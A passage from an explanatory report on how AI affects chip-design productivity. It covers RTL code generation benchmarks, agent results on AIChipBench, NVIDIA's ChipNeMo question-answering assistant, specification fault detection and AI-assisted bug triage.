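High-level languages prevent bugs by shortening the code, and SemiWiki reports that teams on 40% of FPGA projects and 30% of ASIC projects say they use them. Lee and colleagues suggest that engineers should reconsider the purpose of these languages if models learn to turn specifications into RTL code reliably. Engineers would still have reason to use them to reduce the amount of code they must check, but not to save typing.

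### Cheap code and bigger ambitions

Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of work is fixed. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get a faster computer tend to take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Chip teams might likewise respond to faster coding by taking on larger projects.

Gustafson's argument works best when the slow part of the job doesn't grow along with the rest, but verification does grow. If a team uses generated code to design a chip with twice as many new blocks, it has at least twice as many blocks to verify, and more ways for them to interact. The team gains more from fast code generation if it discards most of the code. It could have a model write five versions of the queue, compare their size and speed with quick tests, and fully verify only the best one. The chip might then be smaller or faster without being finished any earlier,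 and a measure of hours per project wouldn't show that benefit.

If code were cheaper to write, companies might also design chips they otherwise wouldn't. Hsiao (2026), in *Cadence says chip design demand is broadening beyond AI*, reports that the toolmaker Cadence pointed to space and finance firms that have started designing their own chips. These firms may have many reasons to do so, and the cost of writing RTL code is at most one of them.

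### When the slowest task changes

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. The scarcest task therefore limits total output, even if every other task is available in infinite amounts. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives an example from Jones: software spending is about 2% of the US economy, so making software free would help, but not enormously. By Amdahl's formula, the gain would be about 2%.

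These models show that the figure of 1.15 assumes designers can take over some verification work. Suppose one designer and one verification engineer each work 100 hours on a block. If writing code took no time, the designer would save 25.5 hours and the verification engineer none. For the pair to get 15% more done, the designer would have to take over 12.75 hours of the verification engineer's work. If the designer can't do that work, the verification engineer still needs 100 hours per block and the pair finishes no more blocks than before. The company could hire fewer designers, but it would not get its chips sooner. Designers already spend half their time on verification, so some of the work can probably move. But Lee and colleagues stress that roles in chip design are much less interchangeable than in software.

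The bottleneck can also move. Once coding takes no time, verification takes 85% of the remaining time, so speeding it up matters more. If AI instead made all verification ten times faster while design stayed the same, coding would rise from 12.75% of the work to 39%, and cutting coding time to zero would then give a speed-up of 1.63 instead of 1.15. Faster coding therefore has little effect only while the rest of the work stays slow. Wang accepts that better models may speed up verification too.

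Economists disagree about how long such bottlenecks hold back growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are automated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The order of the tasks matters as well as their size. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps that AI can perform in an unbroken chain, with a person checking only the final output. Suppose an agent writes the queue, writes its testbench, runs the simulation and repairs the faults. If an engineer spends half an hour checking after every step, the checks take two hours in total, compared with half an hour for a single check at the end. But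 errors can accumulate along the chain. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 66% of the time. If the model is good at coding but poor at debugging, an engineer has to step in partway through. Improving its debugging could then save the checks between steps as well as debugging time, but adding up the hours for each task would miss the saved checks. In a chip project, the final check also has to include tests that the agent didn't write, because otherwise its misreading of the specification could go undetected through all four steps.

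## How well does AI write the design code itself?

Bugs in generated code can waste more time than fast coding saves, so a model's usefulness depends heavily on the quality of its code. Researchers have built a series of tests to measure that quality.

### One pass or a loop

In the simplest set-up, a model receives a specification, usually a few paragraphs of English and a list of the block's inputs and outputs, and writes the RTL code from top to bottom. Nothing checks the code before the engineer sees it. For the small queue described earlier, the code may look normal but lose an item when a read and a write arrive in the same clock cycle. Youngman and colleagues call this the "syntax trap", in which training rewards plausible text that can still describe a faulty circuit.

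In a loop, the model also gets feedback from tools, such as a compiler's message that two signals have different widths, or the first wrong output in a simulation. The model changes the code and tries again until the tests pass or it runs out of time.

Youngman and colleagues call a one-pass system a generator and a system with such a loop an agent. They argue that the field should move on to orchestrators, which would choose the tools to run across all stages of a project and keep a record of earlier decisions. An orchestrator could go back to the RTL code after a timing failure in layout. They use "agent" more narrowly than usual, for a system that follows a fixed sequence of steps. The coding agents that researchers tested in late 2026 already choose their own next step, so the distinction between agent and orchestrator has become less clear.

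### What a pass rate means

Most studies report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes the benchmark's tests. If a model makes n attempts and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. With five attempts and two passes, pass@1 is 40% and pass@3 is 90%. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

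An engineer benefits from the 90% only if they have a testbench good enough to pick out a working design, and writing that testbench is part of the surrounding work. For the same reason, the official testbench should be hidden from an agent until the end of a fair test. In *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026), for example, the system can test its code only with testbenches it has written itself, and the official one is used to grade its final choice.

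*Kolpona* (Farazi, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can gain from tools and repeated attempts without seeing the official tests. Ten agents write the same block independently, and each compiles and corrects its own code. The system then simulates all ten designs on the same random inputs and groups those that behave identically. It first picks the largest group, but can change its choice after running longer simulations, having the model compare the rival designs with the specification, or replaying any examples in the specification.

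With this method, an open model with 27 billion parameters, running on a single graphics card, improved from 73.1% to 94.9% on the VerilogEval v2 benchmark and from 66.0% to 92.0% on the RTLLM v2.1 benchmark. The RTLLM result is more reliable, because Farazi and colleagues looked at VerilogEval outputs while developing the last selection step. They also made a small edit to the model's weights, but it didn't measurably change accuracy on practice tasks, so nearly all of the gain probably came from the tools and the selection.

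### Easy tests and harder ones

The two best-known benchmarks for RTL generation, VerilogEval and RTLLM, use short problems. *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reference solutions average 16 lines in VerilogEval v2 and 46 in RTLLM v2. GPT-4o, the best model in the original VerilogEval v2 results, had a pass@1 of 63%. Leading systems now exceed 95% on both benchmarks, according to Youngman and colleagues.

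*LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 146 of the 156 problems in the VerilogEval benchmark within five attempts, without agents or tools. Seven of the remaining ten problems were themselves faulty, so the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones.

NVIDIA built a harder benchmark, CVDP, which Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*. About 35 hardware engineers wrote problems for it, and 783 passed quality checks. They include writing and modifying RTL code, fixing bugs, writing tests and answering questions about a design. In June 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@1 of 34% on the code-generation problems. People still quote that figure, but the model is now several generations old. Later scores can be hard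 to compare with it because some cover only part of the benchmark. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), for instance, uses 302 of the problems and excludes all those that involve writing tests and assertions or require an agent to work with several files.

The newer *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 44 modules averaging 62 lines, some of them from open-source processors. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31%, and MAGE, a group of cooperating agents based on a DeepSeek model, scored 37%. These scores are less precise than they look because they give equal weight to three categories, one of which has only six modules. Solving one more of those six raises the score by more than five points.

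RealBench is closer to real projects. It has 60 modules averaging 241 lines and four whole designs: an AES encryption core, an AES decryption core, an SD-card controller and a small processor. In July 2025, o1-preview got 13.3% of the modules right, and no model produced a working whole design. Jin and colleagues predicted that models would overcome these shortcomings within years, and models overcame some of them in about one year. *HINT* (2026) reports a generated AES design and SD-card controller that pass RealBench's tests. The paper leaves out the processor because the released tests for it apply only short signal patterns and don't run any programs.

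### What late-2026 agents can build

The most informative recent test is *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which four agents had to write hardware that runs a small language model. The agents were based on OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Astra 6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The task is hard because the circuit reuses stored values at later steps, so a wrong value can leave the current output correct but spoil the output several steps later.

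To be accepted, a design had to pass synthesis and match an executable reference bit for bit on inputs the agent had never seen, including after a reset and when the memory responded late. The reference designs have between 6,843 and 31,884 lines of RTL. The agents' average acceptance rates across the twelve tasks ranged from 48% to 61%.

| Benchmark | Average length of a reference design | Best result reported above | Date |
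|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 16 lines | Over 95% | 2026 |
| RTLLM | 46 lines | Over 95% | 2026 |
| ChipBench | 62 lines | 37% | February 2026 |
| CVDP | Mixed tasks | 34% | June 2025 |
| RealBench, modules | 241 lines | 13% | July 2025 |
| RealBench, whole designs | 3,537 lines | AES design and SD-card controller pass | August 2026 |
| AIChipBench | 6,843 to 31,884 lines (range) | 61% | November 2026 |

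The longest designs have one of the better scores, so length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The AIChipBench agents used newer models, had between 5 and 30 hours per attempt and could run tools throughout. Engineers had also given them a lot of help by defining every rounding decision, building the executable reference and writing public tests that identified the first wrong stored value.

Wang and colleagues tested how much that help mattered in a separate experiment on three of the tasks, varying only the feedback the agent got from a failed test. The share of attempts that led to an accepted design was 38% when the feedback covered only wrong outputs, 54% when it also showed that some stored value was wrong, and 77% when it gave the location of the first wrong value. With the location, agent time per accepted design also fell by half, from 13.4 hours to 6.5. Doubling the success rate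 of the same models through better feedback is strong evidence that the work around code generation matters, although a team that already has a good reference model and testbench can get the benefit without much extra labour.

The agents were less successful when they started from scratch. Given only interface declarations, arithmetic components and supporting files, they built an acceptable full-size design in 26% to 40% of attempts, depending on the task. Time also limited the agents. One complete run of the checks and synthesis took 162 minutes on one of the smaller full-size designs, and about a quarter of all attempts ended without a submission because the agent reached its time limit or another limit.

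### Passing the tests and being correct

Youngman and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2% of generated designs that pass their testbench fail formal equivalence checking, which tests mathematically whether two designs behave identically for all inputs. The figure comes from RealBench, in which Jin and colleagues compared generated code with reference designs. It covers only code that GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, wrote for RTLLM v2 and that passed RTLLM's testbenches.

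The result therefore reflects one old model and one set of rather weak tests. A mismatch also isn't always a bug, because two correct queues can differ if the specification doesn't define what an empty queue should output. When Jin and colleagues used their own stricter testbenches on RealBench's modules, GPT-4-Turbo's score still fell from 9.4% to 4.4% under formal checking, but o1-preview's stayed at 13.3%.

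RealBench is also the source of the claim that models fail completely on designs beyond roughly 3,500 lines, but that figure is the average length of the four whole designs on which every model failed, not a threshold. The parts of the AES encryption core add up to fewer than 500 lines and those of the processor to more than 10,000, so the models of mid-2025 also failed on designs far shorter than 3,500 lines. The agents of late 2026 succeed on designs far longer than that. In AIChipBench, accepted designs built from interfaces added a median of 6,154 to 34,300 lines, depending on the task.

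The worry is still justified, though. Wang and colleagues took 69 designs that had passed every check, including the hidden ones, and tested them again with new inputs and conditions. Forty-five failed at least once within the number of steps that the original tests had required. Of the individual test sequences, 96% came out exactly right, but a chip that fails in one sequence out of 32 may need a respin.

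Just 9 of the 85 failing sequences involved only new input. The others involved late memory responses, a reset in the middle of work or a start with data already stored, which are situations a verification engineer would put on a test plan. The three reference designs passed every test. Engineers had written one by hand and assembled the other two from agent-drafted components that they had reviewed and edited. Three designs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that agents can do a good share of the writing if competent people check the result.

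### From specification to layout

Some agents have gone beyond RTL code, including one that took Krishna and colleagues' small processor to a finished layout. In AIChipBench, the agents' work ended at RTL code, and ordinary tools placed and routed the designs for an FPGA. In the tasks that involved improving an existing design, the tools successfully placed and routed 925 of the 965 correct designs in all three runs. Wang and colleagues also ran eight agent designs on a real board, where power consumption was close to the estimate. They didn't attempt an ASIC layout, which would need a factory's cell libraries and further physical checks.

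With help, newcomers have taken generated code as far as an ASIC layout. *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) describes a student competition that required teams to generate their hardware by prompting a language model. In 2026 it attracted 604 participants in 108 teams, and 69% of the participants had never used Verilog. The organisers gave every team the same small processor to start from, and each team added its own block. Teams had graduate mentors and free design tools, and they received new requirements each month. They could correct code by hand if they documented the changes.

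Twenty-two teams finished all four phases. The two winning designs were an encryption accelerator and a controller for a serial connection. Both passed the factory's design-rule checks and the check that the layout matched the schematic, and the organisers submitted them for manufacture at 130 nanometres. Passing these checks shows that the designs could be manufactured, but not that the finished chips work.

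It is impressive that people with so little experience got this far, but the competition had no comparison group without language models, so it is unclear how much the models helped. Four out of five teams dropped out, though many people abandon free competitions for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Mirfasihi and colleagues conclude that making the first RTL code easier to write doesn't remove the difficulty of verification, timing closure and physical design.

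### The case for caring about code

The earlier estimate that instant design code would raise a typical team's output by only about 15% may miss much of the value of a model that codes well, because agents do a lot of the surrounding work by writing code. An agent might find out why 200 tests failed overnight by writing a short program that extracts the first error from each log and counts how often each one occurs. It might write another program to compare 50 timing reports. Testbenches and tool scripts are code too. If coding skill drives all of this work, a better code generator speeds it up even if nobody uses the generator to write RTL.

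Some evidence supports the idea that writing RTL and writing software draw on a shared skill. Farazi and colleagues edited a few neurons in a model with 4 billion parameters, using only RTL practice problems, and its score on one set of Python problems rose from 67.7% to 77.5%. But some of the edits only stopped the model from reasoning endlessly, so part of what carried over was the ability to finish reasoning rather than knowledge of code.

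Older results also show that a model that writes good RTL code doesn't necessarily write good tests. In CVDP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned 48% of specifications into correct RTL code but wrote only 6% of the requested testbench checkers correctly, although both tasks use the same family of languages. ChipBench includes a task of writing reference models in Python. On self-contained modules, Claude 4.5 Opus did about as well at this task as at writing Verilog (40% against 37%), but its Python models failed for every processor part and every module built from smaller ones. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps. These results suggest that an agent needs coding skill for most of the surrounding work, but also has to know what the design should do and which situations could break it.

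The benefit of using AI to try many versions of a design depends on how often the attempts succeed. In AIChipBench, Wang and colleagues gave agents a correct design and asked them to make it at least 5% faster while using at most 2% more logic. The agents succeeded in 569 of 1,536 attempts, and each agent's median speed gain was between 12% and 17%. Most of the improvements remained after placement and routing. More than a third of the attempts ended without a correct design, which would be a poor record for an engineer but matters less when the team can discard the failures. Identifying the failures still took computing time, and each success took between 25 and 43 hours of agent time, including the failed attempts.

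### The case for spending on verification instead

In the SemiWiki article *AI RTL Generation versus AI RTL Verification*, Murphy (2025) argues that investment in AI would bring a better return in verification than in RTL generation. Most chips reuse existing blocks, which even start-ups can license. For new blocks, according to Murphy, writing the RTL code is easier than making an original idea work within limits on power, speed and area. Murphy also argues that debugging takes so much time that even a partly successful tool could be worthwhile, for example by sending each failure to the right team.

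Murphy calls this view a "gut feel" and takes the figures on time from the Siemens-funded survey, so the article adds an argument but little new evidence. In support, Murphy also wrote that designers accept about 25% of the RTL code that AI suggests. That figure is now dated because it describes a form of autocompletion, in which a model fills in a few lines after a comment. It is weak evidence about agents that work for hours and test their own code. Other engineers in the industry shared some of Murphy's caution at the time. In Xu, Wang and colleagues' *Revolution or Hype?* (2025), Leon Stok of IBM considered language models already useful for explaining design tools and summarising their reports, but too imprecise for final sign-off.

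Murphy's best point is about partial success. A tool that sends half of the night's failures to the right team saves people some work, provided its mistakes are easy to spot. A queue that works in 31 of 32 test sequences loses more than 1/32 of its value, because somebody still has to discover that it has a fault and find it. Partly correct code has some value as a draft, but how much depends on how hard it is to check.

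Reusing old blocks reduces the amount of new code in a chip, but code generation is still useful because engineers often have to adapt those blocks to a new purpose. Agents are better at this than at starting from nothing. On the four AIChipBench targets that agents attempted both ways, they succeeded in 58% of attempts when they adapted a working accelerator and in 34% when they built one from its interfaces.

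## Can AI answer engineers' questions and sort bug reports?

Engineers often need someone to explain how an old block works before they can adapt it, but the designer who wrote it may be busy or retired. Liu and colleagues, who built NVIDIA's ChipNeMo models, warn that engineers who don't get an explanation may write code based on mistaken assumptions and lose time debugging it later.

Each question also takes somebody else's time. Suppose a junior engineer asks a senior colleague how the small queue behaves after a reset. The colleague is in meetings and gets to the question three hours later, then takes ten minutes to answer it and ten more to get back into their own work. The company loses 20 minutes of the senior engineer's time, plus whatever part of the three hours the junior engineer couldn't use. That part could be almost nothing if the junior engineer had other work to do, or all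 three hours if the question held up their only urgent task. An assistant that answers in a minute saves both people's time if the answer is right.

### From documents to an answer

Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the queue has a status register that software can read. One of its bits, OVERFLOW, turns on when data arrives at a full queue, and the engineer asks whether a reset clears it.

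Before anyone asks a question, the assistant's builders split the company's documents into short passages. Liu and colleagues split about 1,800 documents into 67,000 passages of around 512 characters each, the length of a short paragraph. The table describing OVERFLOW ends up in one passage and the rules for resets in another.

An embedding model, which is usually much smaller than the model that writes the answer, then turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores each list with a link to its source.

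The embedding model also turns the question into a list of numbers, and the system fetches the passages whose lists are closest to it (eight passages in ChipNeMo's retrieval test). The language model receives these passages along with the question. In this example, the register table describes OVERFLOW as a "sticky" error bit. According to the reset section, sticky bits survive a warm reset, which is a restart without loss of power, so that software can read them after a crash. Only switching the power off and on clears them. The assistant should therefore answer that it depends on the kind of reset, and cite both passages so that the engineer can check them.

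### Where the answers go wrong

The reset section doesn't contain the name OVERFLOW, so the search may miss that section. The model then has only the register table, which shows that software clears the bit by writing a 1 to it. It might answer that no reset clears the bit, and cite a real passage in support.

In *ChipMind*, Xing, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested how well a single search finds the passages needed to answer questions about an industrial specification of about 51,000 tokens, or word fragments. They wrote 25 questions, some of which required combining up to twelve pieces of information. The search found 70.5% of the needed passages. A question tends to resemble the first passage in a chain of facts but not the later ones, so the search ranks the later ones too low.

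When ChipMind's model detects a gap in its reasoning, it searches again with a narrower question, such as which resets clear sticky bits, and it keeps fetching passages until new ones stop changing its summary of the evidence. It also stores the specification as a network of signals, conditions and actions. This raised the share of necessary passages found to 99.2%. On a scale where 1 means an answer contains all the right facts and no others, ChipMind scored 0.95, against 0.79 for GPT-4.1 with a single search. Another system that organises documents as a network scored only 0.55, so the structure doesn't always help.

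The improvement is large, but it was measured on 25 questions about one document. The comparison also left out the obvious alternative of giving the model the whole specification. GPT-4.1 can take in far more than 51,000 tokens at once. A company's entire archive still has to be searched, but a single specification may not.

Manuals for design tools are also hard to search. Their passages repeat the same vocabulary so often that the best candidates get nearly equal search scores, according to *From Chunks to Functional Evidence* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). For example, the default value, syntax and restrictions of a command for building a power grid in OpenROAD, an open-source layout tool, appear in three different places. The paper's system groups such passages by the function they describe before anyone asks a question. On 100 questions about 33 documents, it scored 0.473 for overlap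 with the wording of reference answers, compared with about 0.35 for ordinary retrieval. This measure is a poor test of correctness, since "a warm reset clears the bit" and "a warm reset never clears the bit" overlap almost completely.

Documents also go out of date. When somebody edits a manual, Qiu and colleagues' system reprocesses only that manual and updates the groups that depend on it, so frequent updates are practical. That doesn't help if a designer changed the queue in a late patch and nobody corrected the specification. The assistant will then describe the old behaviour and correctly cite the specification for it. If the RTL code were indexed too, the assistant could at least show that the code and the specification disagree.

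If no passage contains the answer, the model may invent an answer. Citations make this easier to catch, but only if the engineer opens them. Junior engineers have the most to gain from an assistant but are the least likely to notice when an answer sounds wrong.

Confidentiality can also leave gaps in the assistant's answers. Chip companies hold documents from customers, factories and suppliers that only certain employees may read, so the assistant has to apply each user's permissions before it searches. Two engineers can therefore get different answers to the same question, and the one with less access may not know that anything is missing. Permissions are harder to enforce if a model has been trained on confidential documents, because there is no reliable way to make it withhold what it learnt from them. However, a company that runs its own model doesn't have to send its designs to an outside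 provider, which Liu and colleagues give as one reason for building ChipNeMo.

### How NVIDIA built and tested ChipNeMo

This kind of assistant began with NVIDIA's ChipNeMo. NVIDIA asked its design teams how they might use a language model and sorted their ideas into four groups: code generation, answering questions, analysis and reporting, and triage (help with debugging from logs and reports). It chose one application from each of the first three groups, which were writing scripts for design tools, answering engineers' questions through a chatbot, and summarising and assigning bugs, and left triage for later.

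The first version, in 2023, had 43 billion parameters. The fullest results come from a revised paper, which describes models based on Meta's Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues continued Llama 2's training on 24.1 billion tokens, over 90% of them from NVIDIA's own specifications, code, tests and bug records. Design code made up 47% of the collected material, but they cut it to about a quarter of the training and raised documentation from 18% to 34% to help the model understand the subject better. For the largest model, this took 20,500 hours of GPU time, or 1.2% of the time for Llama 2's original training. They then trained it on general conversations and about 1,400 examples written by NVIDIA's experts.

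To test the chatbot, designers wrote 88 questions about specifications, testbenches and the system that builds the design. They also wrote a reference answer to each question and marked the passage that contained the necessary information. People then rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 7.

The scripting test covered two tools, a private NVIDIA tool that uses Python, and a commercial timing tool that uses Tcl, a common scripting language in chip design. A program checked the short scripts of one to four lines, and a model passed if any of five attempts was right. Engineers marked the hard scripts out of 10, and these came from real work.

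Liu and colleagues picked 30 bug records that were hard to summarise quickly, mostly because of long comment histories. The models wrote a technical and a managerial summary of each record and recommended whom to assign the bug to. They had to process long records in pieces, summarising each piece and then summarising the summaries.

The table gives the best result of any 70-billion-parameter version of ChipNeMo in each test.

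| Task | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | ChipNeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, without retrieval (1–7) | 2.84 | 1.81 | 5.12 |
| Questions, with retrieval (1–7) | 4.52 | 3.86 | 5.68 |
| Easy scripts, private tool | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Easy scripts, timing tool | 20% | 7% | 84% |
| Hard scripts, private tool (0–10) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Hard scripts, timing tool (0–10) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Technical bug summaries (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.35 | 5.05 |
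| Managerial bug summaries (1–7) | 6.25 | 4.95 | 5.35 |
| Bug assignment (1–7) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.45 |

The paper's headline score of 6.0 for the chatbot covers only questions for which the search found the marked passage. When the search missed it, the same version scored 4.78. The averages imply that the search succeeded for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the questions. ChipNeMo without search still scored higher than GPT-4 with search, so training on internal documents gave a real advantage in 2023. It is unclear whether that advantage would remain against the models of late 2026, which are far better at searching and reading.

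GPT-4 got zeros on the private tool, but it was at a disadvantage. It had never seen the tool's commands, and it didn't get the retrieved documentation that helped ChipNeMo score 77% and 84%. Retrieval improved the short scripts but lowered the marks for hard ones from 3.6 to 2.3 on the private tool and from 2.9 to 0.8 on the timing tool. Descriptions of single commands are apparently not enough for a model to work out how to combine them.

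GPT-4 scored highest in all three bug-report categories. No version of ChipNeMo scored above 5 in all of them, and the main version's assignments scored only 4.27, lower than those of the Llama 2 chat model that NVIDIA hadn't trained. Liu and colleagues suggest that summarising requires less specialised knowledge than the other tasks.

These scores rate answers and don't measure hours saved. A summary that scores 6 out of 7 might save an engineer half an hour of reading, or no time at all if the engineer still has to read the whole record before changing the design.

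### NVIDIA's expectations and experience

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that he expected bug summaries to bring the earliest large gain in productivity. A failed test can produce many pages of data that a designer has to act on quickly. Dally said that making designers even 5% more productive would be "a huge win", but NVIDIA couldn't yet claim to have done it. The tool's users at that point were volunteers, who probably liked it more than the average engineer would have.

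He expected bug summaries to bring the quickest benefit, but in the tests a general model did better at them than NVIDIA's own. If he was right, any company willing to let a good general model read its bug records could have had that benefit without training a model for chip design.

By 2026 Dally was emphasising a different use, answering junior designers' questions. At NVIDIA's GTC conference, he described ChipNeMo and a sister model, BugNeMo, which NVIDIA had trained on its design documents, its architecture specifications and the RTL code of every GPU it had ever designed. According to PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on AI*, he said one of the biggest gains came from junior designers. Senior designers used to spend an enormous amount of time explaining simple things to them, such as how a texture unit (the part of a GPU that applies images to surfaces)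 works, but now the juniors ask ChipNeMo. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* quotes him calling it "a very patient mentor". Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that ChipNeMo also summarises bug reports and sends them to the right designers.

Questions like the one about texture units suit the technology well, because a single well-written document may contain the whole answer. In Xing and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 with one search scored 0.82 on questions that one paragraph could answer and 0.63 on those that required finding settings across several modules.

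NVIDIA still uses the system after three years, which is modest evidence that engineers find it useful. But neither PC Gamer nor Tom's Hardware reports how many hours it saves, and NVIDIA has a financial interest in praising language models because it sells the hardware they run on.

### Finding faults in a specification

Engineers also read specifications to find problems. If one section of the queue's specification gives it 16 slots and another implies 17, catching the contradiction before anyone writes the code saves a lot of work.

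*SpecRead* (Huang and Liu, 2026) tests whether models can find faults in specifications by planting some in OpenTitan's. The planted faults change a number, reverse a rule, make a table disagree with the text or delete a condition. The test also includes unaltered passages that look suspicious but are correct. Ministral-3B, a very small model, flagged all 171 passages with a planted contradiction, but also 21 of the 41 correct ones. It flagged the passage and pointed to the right place in only 48% of the faulty passages.

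False alarms matter because most odd-looking passages are fine. If a specification had five real contradictions and 100 passages that only looked odd, a tool with this error rate would report the five contradictions and about 51 of the harmless passages, and an engineer would have to check them all.

Specifications can also disagree with code. To prevent this, engineers trace requirements, which means linking each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. When a requirement changes, engineers can follow the links to see what else has to change. Tracing depends on judging whether a piece of code does what a sentence in the specification requires. Huang and Liu test how well models make this judgement by altering one or a few lines of RTL code and confirming in simulation that the behaviour changes. Ministral-3B reported a violation in all 41 of the unaltered excerpts,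 so its warnings were no use for telling good code from bad.

These results don't show how well frontier models would perform, because those models are much more capable. The agents in AIChipBench wrote thousands of lines of correct RTL code from written requirements, which they couldn't have done without understanding the requirements well. However, engineers had already removed the ambiguities that a real specification would still contain.

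Xing and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to using language models in chip design has shifted from generating code to understanding long specifications. Popular RTL benchmarks, they note, give the model fewer than 1,000 tokens to read, while the specification for I2C, a simple and common connection between chips, has 49,000 and the manual for one open-source processor core has 195,000. These figures show that the benchmarks leave out most of the reading that real designs require. They are weaker evidence that code generation matters less, because a model that misreads the specification writes the wrong code, so better reading would improve the design code as well as the work around it. Huang and Liu add that when a model fails an ordinary RTL benchmark, nobody can tell whether it misunderstood the requirement or understood it and made a mistake in the code.

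### From plain words to constraints

Engineers describe some specifications only informally. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, chip-design researcher Igor Markov gives the example of the metal networks that carry power and ground across a chip. Engineers sometimes explain the geometry to each other in ordinary words, and someone then has to turn that description into formal constraints for a tool. This took a couple of days by hand and takes a couple of hours with AI, according to Markov, but someone still has to check the output.

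The saving is large for the task but probably small for the project. If a team of 20 does this five times a year and saves 14 hours each time, it saves 70 of its roughly 36,000 working hours, or 0.2%, before subtracting checking time. Markov's figure is also one expert's estimate, not a measurement. But chip design involves many such small translations, like turning a sentence into a constraint or a table into a configuration file, and the combined saving could be considerable.

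### Sending a bug to the right person

A bug report sent to the wrong team delays the fix, because that team has to work out that the fault lies elsewhere before passing it on. There is little public evidence on how well AI routes bug reports to the right team in chip design, so the best comparisons come from firmware, telecommunications and software.

*TianoForge* (2026) is the closest to hardware. It covers bug reports about TianoCore, open-source firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads. The system rejects invalid reports, finds duplicates, predicts priority and recommends a developer. Finding duplicates could be especially valuable after a chip's overnight regression, when a single fault might make 60 tests fail. If 60 engineers each got one of those reports, most of their work would be wasted, even if each assignment was sensible.

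Two reports of the same bug can look quite different, though. One might describe missing data after a reset and the other a wrong checksum in a test of the whole chip. In *TeleDoCTR*, a system from Nokia Bell Labs, Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu (2026) therefore count two trouble tickets as similar if experts traced them to the same fault, whatever their wording. They train a search model on such pairs. For a new ticket, the system picks the team, retrieves similar old tickets and drafts a report with the likely cause and remedy. On real telecom tickets, it did better than general-purpose models at all three tasks, but engineers first use separate tools to pick out the relevant lines from the logs.

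Ericsson has worked on the same problem. *CREST* (2025) describes how its trouble reports record a headline, a priority, the responsible team, the product and the type of fault, and how retrieving similar solved reports can speed up the repair. An engineer who finds that a colleague fixed nearly the same fault last year may not need to ask anyone. (Finding the cause of a fault that nobody has seen before is a harder problem.)

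Records of past bug assignments become outdated as teams change. HKU SPACE's *How Miro uses Amazon Bedrock to boost software bug routing accuracy* (2026) reports that teams at Miro, a software company with nearly 100 engineering teams, merge, split and take over each other's products. A model trained on last year's assignments will keep sending bugs to a team that no longer exists until somebody retrains it. A system that looks up documents avoids this if someone keeps them current. Salesforce's *How AI reduced customer bug triage* instead describes a model trained on years of engineers' decisions. That may be reasonable for classifying kinds of bugs, which change more slowly than teams do.

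Accuracy is the other limit. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well a model could suggest developers to handle bugs from two large open-source projects, Eclipse and Mozilla. The developer who had received the bug was among the model's top ten suggestions up to 75% of the time, but was its first choice much less often. Some of the "wrong" suggestions may have been people who could have fixed the bug equally well. Still, while a list of ten names helps a team lead decide who should get a bug, it isn't accurate enough for assigning bugs automatically.

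*Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) has a manager or team lead review each assignment, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a lead assigns 40 bugs a day at five minutes each. Assigning them automatically would save 200 minutes, but if the model misdirected four more bugs than the lead would have, and each mistake took two hours of other people's time, the team would lose 480 minutes. If the lead instead spent one minute checking each suggestion and caught those four mistakes, the team would save 160 minutes a day, less the time needed to reassign those bugs.

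## Can AI find out why a test failed?

Once a failure reaches the right engineer, they still have to find its cause. Debugging takes 47% of verification engineers' time, so a tool that did it well could save more hours than one that wrote all the design code.

Suppose a designer makes the timing repair described earlier, which stores the small queue's "ready" signal for one cycle and can make a full queue lose an item. Nobody has noticed the bug yet. That night the team runs 400 tests on the whole chip and 60 fail, most with a checksum error in a block some distance from the queue.

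### Sorting the failures

A program can group failures that share a cause by comparing their logs. It cuts each log down to the first error, since later errors are often consequences of it, and blanks out the times, addresses and data values. Logs that then look alike go into one group. An embedding model can also match messages that describe the same thing in different words. Suppose this produces three groups: 50 tests with a wrong checksum, six that couldn't get a simulator licence, and four that timed out waiting for data.

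A language model can summarise each group and compare it with the previous day's code changes. *LLM4Log*, a 2026 review of language models for log analysis, describes systems used in software operations that combine logs with performance measurements, code and old tickets to suggest a cause and sometimes a fix. Chip engineers have an advantage over software operations teams because they can usually repeat a failed simulation exactly and record every signal.

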